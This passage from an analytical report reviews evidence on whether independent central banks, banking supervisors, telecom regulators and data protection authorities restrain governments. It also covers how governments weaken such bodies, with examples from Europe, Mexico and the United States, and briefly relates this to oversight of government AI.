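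David Romer looked at the charts for each country. In 34 of the 40 reformers, inflation relative to the world average rose or showed no clear change from its previous course. It clearly fell in the other six: Argentina, Mongolia, Nicaragua, Peru, Turkey and Uruguay. All six are in the middle group, which contains only slightly more than half of the reformers. Six reformers picked at random would all come from that group about one time in 50.

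However, Romer also showed that the averaging misclassifies some countries. The relevant constraints should be those a government faced when it reformed, not 20 years earlier. Turkey and Uruguay had held the highest possible score for a decade before their reforms, and Mongolia for at least three years. Peru's score was very low from the year before its reform until six years after. Of the six successes, three had strong constraints at the time and one had weak ones. That leaves Argentina and Nicaragua, and Argentina had also tied its currency to the dollar shortly before its reform.

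This is the most damaging criticism because it removes the pattern itself, not just its statistical significance. Romer thought a simpler prediction, which the study did not test, was more likely to hold up: among countries that start with the same inflation, reform should work better where the law binds politicians more tightly.

The lack of an effect in countries with strong constraints is also open to doubt. Michael Woodford, another economist in the discussion, noted that the important changes in these countries often didn't coincide with new central bank laws. Sweden and Britain probably made their most important changes in 1992, after a currency crisis and several years before they passed their laws. In the United States, the turning point was Paul Volcker's appointment as head of the Federal Reserve, which needed no new law. If a central bank already acts independently when parliament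 writes its independence into law, a before-and-after comparison will show no effect.

### The seesaw effect

A government that loses one policy tool may use another. Acemoglu and colleagues call this the seesaw effect, and their main example is Colombia. In the 1970s President Misael Pastrana, who had won a disputed election, directed the central bank to give easy credit to various firms and industries, and inflation rose. President Ernesto Samper also needed support in the mid-1990s, during a scandal over money from the Cali drug cartel. By then the central bank was independent, so his government relied more on higher public sector wages and military spending. The bank largely offset the effect on inflation by tightening monetary policy.

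In the model, the lobby first seeks the favour that benefits it most. When reform makes that favour too expensive, the lobby seeks another. If the replacement is worth less to the lobby and does more harm to the public, the reform can leave both worse off.

There is some evidence of this. In countries with intermediate constraints, government spending rose by about 1% of GDP immediately after reform and by 5% of GDP in the long run. Spending did not rise significantly in the other two groups in the main estimates. This result is weaker than the one on inflation. Among the reformers alone, the long-run rise is 6.6% of GDP and statistically significant, but it is no longer significant once the model allows reform to have delayed effects on spending.

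Higher spending may not be a new form of patronage either. Acemoglu and colleagues found no significant effect on budget balances, which suggests governments may have raised more revenue as well. A country that has just ended high inflation may be able to afford more public services. The Colombian case is better evidence of a seesaw than the averages are, because it shows what the government wanted and which tool it had lost. It is also a reason to judge any reform, including one of AI oversight, partly by which policy tools the government can still use.

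### Did low inflation come first?

Independence may be a result of low inflation as well as a cause. A Congressional Research Service review, *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance*, notes the objection that a desire for economic stability may lead countries to create independent central banks. West Germany is the usual example. Its voters remembered hyperinflation, and the 1957 law on its central bank reflected their strong dislike of inflation. Such voters might have kept inflation low under almost any law.

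In developing countries, inflation and the turnover of central bank governors seem to affect each other. Cukierman and colleagues found that high turnover in one decade predicted higher inflation in the next, and that high inflation predicted higher turnover. They describe a vicious circle in which inflation damages the bank's reputation, the government gains influence over it, and inflation gets worse.

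They tried to isolate the effect of turnover on inflation by predicting turnover from earlier data, including inflation in the previous decade, and the estimated effect grew. But this method is valid only if past inflation affects present inflation solely through turnover. That is probably false, because their own results show that inflation persists strongly from one decade to the next.

The timing of reforms raises a similar problem. In Bolivia, Chile and Greece, inflation started falling before the central bank became independent. To check whether this explained their results, Acemoglu and colleagues added a variable that switches on five years before each reform. They found no general decline before reform in the middle group. If anything, inflation among the reformers in that group rose by 0.070 on the transformed scale before reform, then fell by 0.132. The rise is imprecisely estimated,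 but taken at face value it means that about half of the fall only reversed a recent increase. When countries reform during a crisis, the reform may appear to lower inflation by more than it did, because some of the fall would have happened anyway.

*The political economy of reforms in Central Bank design* (Romelli, 2022) confirmed the timing problem with much better data, covering every legal reform in 154 countries between 1972 and 2017. Countries tended to strengthen their central banks' independence after periods of high inflation, when they received loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), or when their neighbours had more independent banks. Foreign pressure and bouts of inflation mattered more in developing economies, while domestic politics mattered more in rich ones.

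Zimbabwe's 1995 central bank law followed pressure from an IMF mission. Reforms made to satisfy a foreign lender leave the government less choice over timing, but they may also be the least likely to work, because a government that never wanted an independent central bank has a strong reason to undermine it.

Later research on inflation has had mixed results. Garriga (2016), who compiled another large dataset, lists many studies that link independence to lower and steadier inflation. Romelli agrees that the two generally go together, but notes that the link sometimes disappears in other countries and periods, or when researchers account for factors such as openness to trade. The link between inflation and governors' turnover is not very robust either. In former socialist economies, formal independence made no difference early in market reform, but mattered once reform had gone further.

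Differences in how studies measure independence explain some of the disagreement. Of the two best-known indices of formal independence, one lacks 40% of the criteria in the other. Romelli's index combines them and adds new items, bringing the total to 42 criteria. The IMF paper *A New Measure of Central Bank Independence* (2024) proposes another index.

It is reasonable to think that central bank independence lowers inflation, since the theory is plausible and the link appears in many datasets. But the evidence is weaker than the policy's popularity suggests, and nobody can reliably estimate how much a new independence law would lower inflation in a given country.

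### Banking regulators and divided power

Many countries also give independence to the bodies that supervise banks. Jordana and Rosas (2014), in *When do autonomous banking regulators promote stability?*, studied 79 countries between 1971 and 2009 and found that this independence made banking crises less likely, but only where there were few veto players.

The two researchers explained why in *Making regulatory agencies independent is not always a recipe for better decision-making* (2014), which draws on their wider sample of 81 countries. Independence helps most where a president faces a weak parliament or where one party often has an absolute majority, as in Spain at the time. Such governments can act on impulse. They can still close an independent agency or reverse its decisions, but doing so takes time and political effort. Where several parties or institutions share power, as in the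 United States, they already slow bad decisions, so an independent regulator adds little.

Jordana and Rosas also think that a regulator can be too secure. Its officials may try less hard if many actors, called veto players, would have to agree before anyone could abolish or punish it. Hanretty and Koop found that veto players make regulators more independent in practice, and if Jordana and Rosas are right, the same protection makes them less effective. But the crisis data don't show that officials tried less hard, because divided power could make independence unnecessary even if they worked just as hard. The higher ratings of independent competition authorities are evidence against Jordana and Rosas's explanation.

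Philip Keefer and David Stasavage, by contrast, argued in the early 2000s that central bank independence lowers inflation only where checks and balances stop the government from reversing it. The findings may conflict partly because central banks and banking regulators do different jobs. A central bank needs people to believe today that nobody will overrule it for years, while a banking regulator can do good just by delaying a reckless decision. But concentrated political power doesn't guarantee that independence will help. Britain often has single-party majorities, and its independent Financial Services Authority failed to prevent the 2008 financial crisis.

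Newer work on bank supervision is more favourable to independence in general. *Does regulatory and supervisory independence affect financial stability?* (Fraccaroli, Sowerbutts and Whitworth, 2020) compiles reforms in 43 countries from 1999 to 2019 and combines them with data on individual banks. According to a presentation by Sowerbutts, banks were more stable where supervisors had more independence, whatever the bank's size, ownership or political connections. The link was weaker where the central bank was the supervisor or the supervisor had too many responsibilities.

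These results don't rule out the pattern that Jordana and Rosas found. The average effect across 43 countries can be positive even if only some of them benefit, and a bank can become somewhat safer without a national crisis becoming less likely. Governments have also been slow to make bank supervisors independent. *Regulatory independence and financial stability* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, cites the IMF's assessment that supervisors lack adequate independence in 80% of countries.

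## Did independent telecom regulators restrain governments that owned the operator?

Telecom regulators have often had to rule against a government-owned company, which makes them a closer match than central banks for a body that oversees a ministry's AI. When European governments opened their telephone markets to competition in the 1990s, most still owned a large part of the old monopoly, so they were responsible for fair competition but also profited when the monopoly did well.

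### The price of reaching someone else's customer

A new phone company starts with few customers, so most of its customers' calls go to people on the old monopoly's network. The new company pays the monopoly a per-minute charge, called an interconnection rate, to deliver these calls.

Suppose the newcomer sells calls at 4 cents a minute, spends 2 cents on its own costs and pays the monopoly 1 cent for interconnection, leaving a profit of 1 cent. If the interconnection rate rises to 1.5 cents, that profit halves. On 100 million minutes of calls, the monopoly takes in an extra €500,000, and a government that owns 60% of the monopoly has a claim on €300,000 of that. The newcomer could raise its prices instead, but it would lose some customers back to the monopoly.

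A government that owns the operator is most tempted to protect it from competition when it plans to sell its shares, because investors pay more for a company with weak rivals. The economist Michael Beesley, who advised on opening up Britain's telephone market, reportedly said that "privatization is the enemy of liberalization".

EU law required interconnection rates to reflect costs, and regulators could step in when companies failed to agree on them. But experts disagreed about which costs to count and what return on capital to allow, so a regulator could favour the monopoly without openly breaking the rule. EU law also required regulators to be independent of the phone companies, but it didn't explicitly require them to be independent of the government in everything they did. Germany later defended a similar gap for its data protection authorities.

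### Fifteen countries, 1997 to 2003

Edwards and Waverman (2006), in *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes*, tested whether governments gave in to this temptation. They compared local interconnection rates in the 15 countries then in the EU. Some early figures for Greece and Luxembourg are missing, which leaves 101 yearly observations. On average, the state owned 41% of the main operator, ranging from none in Britain to all of it in Luxembourg.

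Average rates fell by about half between 1998 and 2003, from 1.45 euro cents a minute to 0.71. Rates had little to do with costs. A phone network is cheaper to run where people live close together, but densely populated countries did not have clearly lower rates.

To measure formal independence, Edwards and Waverman built the European Union Regulatory Institutions Database, which scores each country's regulator every year on 12 features. Each feature adds up to one point:

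- **Structure:** the agency covers several sectors, has a board instead of a single head, and has operated for at least two years.
- **Appointments:** the legislature helps choose the members, who serve fixed terms that can't be renewed.
- **Resources:** the agency has enough staff and a big enough budget, and its money comes from industry fees or consumer levies.
- **Powers and reporting:** the agency has adequate powers over interconnection, doesn't share its functions with the government, and reports to the legislature as well as to ministers.

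The average score is about 6.5. In 1998 scores ranged from 1.5 in Austria to 8.5 in Italy.

In their preferred model, the part of the interconnection rate that depends on the government and the regulator is

1.757 × P + 0.004 × I − 0.199 × P × I.

P is the state's share of the operator, from 0 to 1, and I is the regulator's score. The model also controls for how urban a country is and for EU-wide changes from year to year. With an average regulator, a fully state-owned operator charges rivals 0.46 cents a minute more than a fully private one, which is a large difference given that the average rate over the whole period was 1.07 cents. Each extra feature of independence reduces this difference by about 0.2 cents.

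The table applies the model to regulators with different scores. The last column uses a second version, in which Edwards and Waverman tried to correct for hidden differences between countries.

| Regulator's score | Extra rate under full state ownership, simple estimate (cents) | Corrected estimate (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 0.86 | 1.07 |
| 6.5 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| 7.5 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 8.5 | 0.07 | −0.31 |

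Where the operator is fully private, the regulator's score makes no visible difference to the rate (coefficient 0.004, standard error 0.036). This makes the result more convincing, because if a strong statute were only a sign of a competent government, it should also go with lower rates where the operator is private. The statute seems to matter only where the government has a financial motive to interfere.

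Independence may still matter for private operators elsewhere. Edwards and Waverman cite research on the 50 US states, where operators were private but the prices for using their networks still depended on whether regulators were elected or appointed.

### Did the statute hold rates down?

Edwards and Waverman suspected that countries with weak traditions of independence write stronger statutes to compensate. Britain scored only 5.75 on their index, although most industry experts considered its regulator the best example in the EU. This pattern could hide part of a statute's effect, as it could among Hanretty and Koop's 87 agencies.

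The corrected version of the model is meant to deal with this by using an instrument, a variable that is related to the regulator's score but has no other connection with interconnection rates. Edwards and Waverman found no natural instrument, so they made one by sorting the observations into low, middle and high thirds by the score itself. This does little to solve the problem, because the thirds are a cruder version of the same score. If a weak tradition of independence pushes a country's score up, it will often push the country into a higher third too. Another reason to prefer the simple estimates is that the corrected ones imply that with a score of 8.5, state-owned operators would charge rivals less than private ones do, which is hard to believe.

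Comparing each country with itself over time is more useful because it removes constant differences in tradition. In a model without the ownership interaction, a one-point rise in a country's score is associated with a fall of 0.22 cents in its rate, or 0.08 cents when the model also compares countries with one another. Past scores also helped predict later rates, but past rates did not help predict later scores. Both findings suggest that statutes influenced rates rather than the reverse.

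The size of the effect is less certain, and the estimate is probably too high for the later years. In the model, state ownership added the same number of cents in 2003 as in 1997, although rates halved over that period. In 2003 the French state owned 59% of France Télécom, the regulator's score was 6.5, and the rate was 0.53 cents. By the simple estimate, about 0.27 cents of that was due to state ownership, so a private France Télécom would have charged 0.26 cents. The lowest rate in any country was Britain's, at 0.44 cents.

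The sample also has fewer than 101 independent observations, because statutes and rates often stay the same from one year to the next. When Edwards and Waverman used only the data from 1997 and 2003, leaving 28 observations, the main coefficients were similar in size but significant only at the 10% level.

The score also measures more than independence. It includes powers, staff, budget and experience, which Hanretty and Koop would keep separate. The result holds when Edwards and Waverman drop any one of the 12 features, so it doesn't depend on any single feature. It might still depend on the features that reflect an agency's capacity, taken together. A regulator with one accountant can't challenge an operator's cost figures as thoroughly as a regulator with ten, however well the law protects its head.

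An earlier study by Johannes Bauer, which Edwards and Waverman discuss, found higher rates where the state owned more of the operator, but no effect from the regulator's independence. It covered the same 15 countries only in 2000, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Because both studies found that rates rose with state ownership, the evidence that governments favoured their own operators is stronger than the evidence that independent regulators stopped them.

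Hanretty and Koop's research on agency heads found that the rule of law mattered more than the statute, but Edwards and Waverman found that neither the rule of law nor political checks on the government affected interconnection rates. They suspect that these broad measures are too crude to capture differences in how EU countries regulated telecoms. The two studies also measure different outcomes, and a government that respects the law may leave a regulator's head in office while still hoping for a ruling on costs that favors the operator it owns.

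### Phone lines in Africa and Latin America

Researchers have few comparable figures on interconnection rates for poorer countries, so they have mostly studied whether reform got more people connected. Access matters more to the public, but it is weaker evidence about the regulator, because the number of phone lines also depends on incomes, investment and technology. Most of these studies also measure independence only by whether the country has a telecom regulator outside the ministry.

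*An Empirical Analysis of Competition, Privatization, and Regulation in Telecommunications Markets* (Wallsten 1999) followed 30 African and Latin American countries from 1984 to 1997 and compared each with itself over time. The table shows the changes associated with selling at least part of the state operator.

| | Without a separate regulator | With a separate regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Phone lines per 100 people | −1.5 | −0.2 |
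| Payphones per million people | about −220 | almost +650 |

A loss of 1.5 lines per 100 people is large for countries that had so few lines. In 1981, Africa had fewer than one telephone per 100 people, and Latin America had 5.5.

A regulator by itself had no clear effect on the number of lines, and it was associated with fewer payphones and less network capacity. Combining a regulator with competition had no significant additional effect. Competition helped with or without a regulator, and each mobile company that was independent of the old operator was associated with almost 0.2 more fixed lines per 100 people and slightly cheaper local calls.

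This pattern makes economic sense because a private monopoly can make money by charging more and connecting fewer people unless a regulator stops it. Wallsten's results support having a regulator when a government sells its operator. They provide little evidence on whether a regulator can restrain a government that owns the operator, because the regulators here restrained private companies.

Fink, Mattoo and Rathindran (2002), in *An assessment of telecommunications reform in developing countries*, studied a larger group of 86 countries from 1985 to 1999. Privatisation and competition each improved performance, but the gains were largest where countries combined both with an independent regulator. These countries had 8% more phone lines and 21% higher productivity than in years of partial or no reform. Technology and other outside factors were already adding about 5% a year to the number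 of lines per person, so the gain in lines from all three reforms equalled a little over a year and a half of ordinary growth. The estimate doesn't separate the regulator's contribution from that of the other two reforms.

Countries also ended up with fewer lines if they allowed competition only after privatisation, instead of at the same time. This fits Beesley's remark, since a government can sell a company for more if it promises to keep rivals out for a few years.

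Gutiérrez (2003), in *The Effect of Endogenous Regulation on Telecommunications Expansion and Efficiency*, used a more detailed measure for 22 Latin American countries from 1980 to 1997. It gives equal weight to six features:

- The phone company doesn't regulate itself.
- The regulator is independent of the government.
- Companies have a way to resolve disputes with it.
- Its roles and objectives are clear.
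- Its procedures are transparent and open to participation.
- It was created by legislation, not by decree.

Countries with higher scores expanded their networks more and ran them more efficiently, even after allowing for privatisation and competition. This is the best evidence from developing countries that regulation itself helps, but independence from the government is only one of the six features. *Effective Regulation in Latin American Countries*, a study from the Mexican research centre CIDE, suggests that the others may matter more. It found that clear roles, transparency and participation were the key features of a strong regulatory design, while an autonomous agency made no significant difference.

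### Reforms that arrive together

Countries rarely create a telecom regulator without making other reforms. Often the same law also opens the market and allows the government to sell the operator. If the number of phone lines then grows, any of these changes could be the cause, and so could a new government that favors investment in general. Wallsten warned that the regulator variable probably measures a country's willingness to reform more than the work of the regulator. Comparisons can also understate the regulator's effect, because countries often reform when their phone service is especially bad.

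*Institutions and Infrastructure Investment in Low and Middle-Income Countries* (Maiorano and Stern, 2007) tries to separate these effects using data on mobile subscribers in 30 countries from 1990 to 2004. It confirms that the reforms occur together. Selling a majority of the fixed-line operator raised the probability of having a separate regulator by nearly 40 percentage points, while national income and political checks on the government did not predict whether a country had one.

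Their estimates of a regulator's effect on mobile use depend heavily on the method. All of the estimates control for whether the country had opened its long-distance market, and all but the first and last also control for privatisation in the equation for mobile use.

| Method | Estimate (log scale) | Implied rise in mobile subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| Each country compared with itself | 0.45 | 57% |
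| The same, allowing for past mobile use | 0.10 in the long run | 11% |
| Arellano-Bond, which corrects a bias in the second method | 0.13 in the long run | 14% |
| Mobile use, income and regulation estimated together | 1.10 | 200% |

Maiorano and Stern call the last estimate unrealistically high, and it's hard to see how a regulator alone could triple the number of subscribers. The first estimate doesn't account for the way mobile use builds on itself, as people buy phones because their friends have them. The middle two are more plausible in size, but neither is reliably different from zero. Maiorano and Stern mark the second as highly significant, but the immediate effect it is based on is 0.019 with a standard error of 0.045, so the marking is probably a mistake. The Arellano-Bond method also works best with many more countries than the 30 here or the 22 in Gutiérrez's study.

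Two other measures of good regulation, a modern telecom law and a regulator with its own funding, had no significant effect on mobile use.

The largest comparison is also discouraging. Estache, Goicoechea and Manacorda examined 204 rich and developing countries between 1990 and 2003 and found that a separate regulator had no effect on the number of fixed lines, while privatising most of the operator increased it. They caution that independence is largely subjective and that regulators may have reasons to claim it when they don't have it. If many of the regulators counted as separate still took orders from a minister, such studies would underestimate the effect of independence.

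The European evidence suffers less from this problem. EU law required most of the 15 countries to open their markets fully on 1 January 1998. Each extra feature of regulator independence went with a 0.199-cent reduction in the state operator's advantage. When Edwards and Waverman controlled for the number of years since a country had opened its market, that reduction shrank only slightly, to 0.175 cents. EU pressure could still have both strengthened regulators and lowered rates, but the model removes any effect of that pressure that was the same in all 15 countries.

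European governments were also giving up the stakes that created the conflict of interest, and the statutes granting regulators the most independence were in countries where the government had little or no stake left. By 2003, only Italy and Portugal had regulators with independence scores high enough to cancel the state operator's whole advantage on the simple estimate. The Italian government then owned 3.5% of its operator, and the Portuguese government owned none of its own.

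The Telecommunications Regulatory Authority of India oversaw a market in which the government still owned the main operator. *The Role of Competition in Institutional Reform of Telecommunications* describes the agency as highly professional and active, and apparently on its way to becoming one of the world's leading telecom regulators. But the agency reached a stalemate with the state-owned company, and in early 2000, less than three years after it began work, India replaced it with two bodies.

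## How do governments weaken regulators that the law protects?

India replaced its telecom regulator openly, but governments can also weaken a regulator less visibly. They can appoint allies, leave seats empty, cut its budget, or take away its staff and powers. Ending the head's term early is harder to hide, and abolishing the agency is impossible to hide.

### Appointing allies

A government that can't give an agency's head orders can choose a head who won't need them. Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *(In)dependent Central Banks*, looked for this in 317 appointments of central bank governors in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020. They applied three tests of independence:

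- The governor had no ties to the government. A tie could be a last job in the executive, an ideology shared with the ruling party, or a relative in its ranks.
- The international press did not portray the appointment as political.
- In a survey of academic economists from the country, more of them thought the governor was independent at the time of appointment than thought the opposite.

A governor's score is the share of three tests that the governor passes. Yannis Stournaras, who went from finance minister to governor of the Greek central bank in 2014, fails the first test and so can't score above 0.67. The average score is 0.55. 44% of governors had no ties to the government, and the most common tie was a shared ideology.

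The test for political ties is loose. François Villeroy de Galhau counts as tied because he had advised Socialist ministers before a Socialist president nominated him to run the Banque de France, which is weak evidence that he would take orders. A tie to one government can also become a liability under the next. Prosecutors later brought a case against Stournaras's wife, who was acquitted after many years, and many people saw the case as pressure on him to resign.

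Still, the score seems to measure something real. A governor whose score is one standard deviation (0.37) higher is about 32% less likely to leave early. Economists looking back also tended to say that governors with higher scores had acted more independently, and this held when Ioannidou and colleagues left the survey out of the score.

Central bank laws became much more protective over these decades, but appointments did not become more independent. Ioannidou and colleagues compared each country with itself over time and found no clear link between legal protection and independent appointments, even when they looked only at the legal rules on governors' appointment, dismissal and terms.

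The link turned negative once a central bank had gained the power to set monetary policy, so that stronger legal protection for governors went with more political appointments. The estimated shift is so large (−1.87, on a score that only runs from 0 to 1) that I trust its direction more than its size. The reversal makes sense as a form of the seesaw effect, because a government that has lost control of interest rates has more reason to care who sets them. A secure term can also keep an ally in office after the government that appointed them has lost an election.

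Inflation was about 24% lower under governors who scored one standard deviation higher, for example 4.6% instead of 6%. Ioannidou and colleagues put the difference at 0.46 percentage points, but they base this on average inflation of 1.82%, which looks too low for a sample that includes Bolivia and Venezuela. The chance of a government debt crisis during these governors' tenures was also 4.1 percentage points lower, when the average chance was 5.5%. There was no such link for banking or currency crises.

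The governors may not have caused these differences, since a government that is short of money has more reason to appoint an ally. Bond prices are better evidence because they change before a new governor has done anything. In the 11 days around an announcement, two-year government bonds returned 0.12% more if the new governor's score was one standard deviation higher. That is only €1.20 on a €1,000 bond, but it suggests investors expect allies to behave differently.

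### Empty seats, budgets and powers

A government can also stop an agency from working by leaving seats on its board empty. Mexico's data protection and transparency authority, INAI, had seven commissioners and needed five to meet. In March 2023, when two seats were already empty, President Andrés Manuel López Obrador vetoed the two people the Senate had chosen to fill them. A third commissioner's term ended that month, and the Senate, where the president's party and its allies had a majority, left all three seats open. INAI's board could not rule on cases until August, when the Supreme Court allowed it to meet with four members.

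Governments more routinely weaken regulators by controlling their budgets. *A Comparative Analysis on Regulatory Independence* (Unan, 2016), a master's thesis on middle-income countries, reports that governments used budget control to keep watch on their telecom regulators in Serbia in 2011 and Poland in 2013. An agency that collects its own fees is harder to pressure this way than one that depends on an annual state grant. Deliberate financial pressure is hard to distinguish from chronic underfunding, which leaves an agency just as short of staff.

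Governments can also leave an agency's head in place but reduce the agency's powers. In 2014 Romania and Poland took away their telecom regulators' power to suspend or revoke companies' licences, though the regulators could still issue fines. A large operator can treat fines as a routine expense, but it can't operate without a licence. Ukraine's regulator lost its enforcement power in 2010 and regained it the following year. The turnover rate and political vulnerability wouldn't reflect any of these changes, because none of them required anyone to leave the agency.

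### Four telecom regulators over ten years

Most studies of formal independence score a statute once, as if it would stay the same. Unan followed the telecom regulators of Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Tunisia from 2006 to 2015, using eight indicators based on data from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecom agency. These included who approves the regulator's decisions and budget, who can overturn its decisions, and what penalties it can impose.

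Egypt's regulator suffered the clearest loss of independence. In 2013, during the upheaval that followed the Arab Spring, its decisions began to require the sector minister's approval, and it stopped reporting to the prime minister. But it had offered little protection even before then. In January 2011, when the regulator was still formally autonomous, the government told network operators to suspend services. Most complied, and the internet was down for about a week.

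The data show a loss of decision-making autonomy in Morocco in 2007 and in Tunisia in 2011, each lasting only one year. Unan found no explanation for the Moroccan change but suggests that market restructuring may have led to political interference. A mistake in the data could also produce a one-year loss.

Jordan's regulator kept its decision-making autonomy throughout. Unan's summary lists a change in budget control in 2008, but the detailed account of Jordan reports no formal change. But in March 2009 the regulator's head resigned, citing political interference and the agency's lack of independence.

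Unan concludes that formal independence can't be permanently preserved. The Egyptian case supports this, but one lasting loss among four regulators doesn't show how common such losses are. The four countries offer better evidence about outside pressure. All of them had signed agreements to make reforms in return for EU money, including a politically independent telecom regulator. The EU could praise or criticise their progress, but Egypt's regulator had no European court to turn to when it lost its autonomy.

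Unan also compared 36 middle-income countries in 2014. Telecom regulators had less formal independence where the state owned more of the sector and in presidential systems. They had more where citizens had stronger political rights. The rule of law and the number of veto players made no significant difference. If state ownership weakens the statute, regulators in largely state-owned sectors are the least likely to get legal protection from the government, although they need it most.

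### Ending a term early

Dismissal gets more attention than the other methods, partly because the dismissed official can talk to the press. In 2014 Nigeria's government removed its central bank governor, Lamido Sanusi, after he accused the national oil company of failing to hand over billions of dollars, as Ioannidou, Kokas and colleagues (2023) note in an earlier version of their study. Turkey's central bank was also independent by law. Its governor Naci Ağbal served just over four months, from November 2020 to March 2021, while President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan was disputing interest rates with the bank.

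Hungary removed its data protection commissioner by closing his office. András Jóri had begun a six-year term in 2008. According to SCL's *Data Protection Independence for Supervisors*, the law allowed early removal only for long incapacity, failure to declare assets, a criminal conviction or a conflict of interest. Without needing any of these grounds, Parliament abolished the office, created a new authority from January 2012, and appointed someone else to lead it.

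### What the EU's court has forbidden

The Hungarian case was the third in which the Court of Justice ruled on the independence of a data protection authority. Its 2010 ruling on Germany forbade state scrutiny of the authorities that supervise private companies. Germany's states changed their laws, and the authorities carried on without ministerial oversight. The federal commissioner's office, which the ruling did not cover, left the Interior Ministry in 2016. The 2010 ruling worked fairly well, probably because no official had lost a job and the legislatures only had to remove a power.

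Austria argued that the German ruling did not require an authority to be organisationally separate from the government. Its data protection commission had members whom no minister could instruct, but it was closely tied to the Federal Chancellery, the head of government's office. In *European Commission v Republic of Austria* (2012), the Court found three faults. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights lists them:

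- The commission's managing member was a federal official under a superior's supervision.
- Its office was part of the Chancellery.
- The chancellor had an unconditional right to information about all of its work.

The law firm Hogan Lovells explains the first fault. An official whose employer decides on performance reviews and promotions tends to take account of that employer's policies, even without being instructed to. The ruling therefore forbids a government from controlling an authority's staff and office, even if it promises not to interfere in the authority's cases. In January 2014, Austria replaced the commission with a separate authority that had its own staff.

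In *Commission v Hungary* (2014), the Court held that a state may reorganise its data protection authority but must let the current head finish the term, unless a legal ground for removal applies. Peers (2014) connects this to the Court's earlier worry about "prior compliance". If a government can end a term by reorganising the office, every commissioner has a reason not to annoy the government.

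Jóri did not get the job back. The ruling came more than two years after the removal, in the year the term would have ended anyway, and the new authority's head stayed in post. Pressure from Brussels did help protect that successor from removal. In April 2012 the Hungarian parliament narrowed the grounds for removing the new head, who until then could lose the post on the prime minister's recommendation after three months of incapacity, according to the Hungarian Government.

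The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, turned much of this into detailed law. Data protection authorities choose their own staff and have separate public budgets. Their members serve at least four years, and a government can dismiss them only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job. A parliament or a government can still appoint them.

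### Mexico abolishes its regulators

Constitutional reforms in 2013 and 2014 made Mexico's telecom regulator (IFT), its competition authority (COFECE) and INAI autonomous bodies outside the executive, so an ordinary law could not abolish them. COFECE also had the strongest statute in the study of star ratings.

Amending the Mexican constitution requires two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber of Congress and a majority of state legislatures. After the June 2024 election, the governing coalition could assemble those votes. An amendment published on 20 December 2024 abolished all three bodies, along with several others. The government argued that they were expensive, duplicated the work of ministries and served private interests.

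In March 2025, most of INAI's powers over personal data passed to the Ministry of Anti-Corruption and Good Government, whose head the president can dismiss at will. The ministry now enforces privacy law against companies and the rest of the federal executive, so the executive oversees its own compliance. Congress, the courts and the remaining autonomous bodies have their own internal supervisors.

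The telecom regulator's successors retained slightly more independence from the president. A July 2025 law gave telecom policy to the new Digital Transformation and Telecommunications Agency, part of the executive, and most regulation to a commission inside that agency. The president nominates the commission's five members and the Senate confirms them. The federal government also owns a telecom company that the commission regulates, so it has the same conflict of interest that European governments had in the 1990s.

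Mexico's trade agreement with the United States and Canada may be one reason for the difference. It requires a telecom regulator that is independent of telecom companies, and trading partners were also watching the new competition commission. The agreement requires laws that protect personal data, but not an independent authority to enforce them.

### The United States ends protection from dismissal

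Mexico had to amend its constitution to end its regulators' independence. In the United States, the Supreme Court ended most federal regulators' protection from dismissal by reinterpreting the existing constitution. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, has five commissioners with seven-year terms. By statute, the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", a limit the Court had upheld in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*.

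In March 2025 President Donald Trump fired the commission's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and cited none of the statutory grounds for removal. Slaughter sued. A district court ordered her reinstatement, and an appeals court refused to block the order because the 1935 precedent directly applied. The Supreme Court then blocked her reinstatement while it considered the case.

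On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the US Supreme Court ruled for the president by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. The majority reasoned that officials who carry out the law use the president's power and must therefore answer to the president, who answers to voters. Germany had made a similar argument to the EU's Court of Justice 16 years earlier and lost. The majority added that freeing officials from presidential control often just makes them more obedient to Congress.

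The ruling directly concerns only the FTC, but dozens of agencies have similar protections that are probably now invalid, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The agencies keep their powers to make rules, judge cases and sue. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, wrote that "the President can effectively exercise all those powers too" (quoted in The Regulatory Review). Congress might never have granted such broad powers if it had expected this, and a president could veto an attempt to take them back.

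On the same day, however, the Court upheld the Federal Reserve's protections by five votes to four in *Trump v. Cook*, relying on the history of early American national banks. Trump had tried to remove Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, in August 2025 over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that a governor must receive notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. Courts can also keep the governor in office while the case continues. The justices did not decide whether Trump may eventually remove Cook, and no court has yet established the facts.

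### What made interference costly

The timing of enforcement seems to matter as much as the wording of the protection. Slaughter and Jóri both had fixed terms and legal limits on removal, but both were out of office while the courts considered their cases. Cook kept her vote on interest rates. A president who wants to remove a Fed governor now has to state charges, hear the reply and keep working with that governor in the meantime. This makes interference harder even if the president eventually wins.

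Mexico's constitutional protection mainly delayed abolition. It could not stop a coalition able to amend the constitution, but the decade of independent decisions it allowed was still valuable. It also failed to keep INAI working in 2023, long before INAI was abolished.

Outside commitments give governments more reason not to weaken a regulator when another body can enforce them and the government wants something in return. Stronger legal protection was less closely linked to political appointments while countries were joining the EU or borrowing from the IMF. But that leverage can fade. Hungary had been an EU member for more than seven years when it closed Jóri's office.

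Protections against dismissal do little to stop a government from appointing allies, because it can wait for a term to end. Limiting what an ally can do in office looks more promising. Ioannidou and colleagues found that a governor's independence score made no difference to inflation in countries where the central bank had an explicit inflation target. The target may have made it harder for a compliant governor to help the government, although countries that adopt targets may differ in other ways.

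Another option is to require the opposition's consent. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of members to be present, or a supermajority vote, before an agency acts. On a commission split between the parties, a supermajority rule would force the president's appointees to win over at least one member from the other party, but it would let a minority block enforcement. A minimum attendance rule would let whoever controls appointments shut the agency down by leaving seats empty, as happened to INAI.

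## Do data protection authorities with more resources enforce more?

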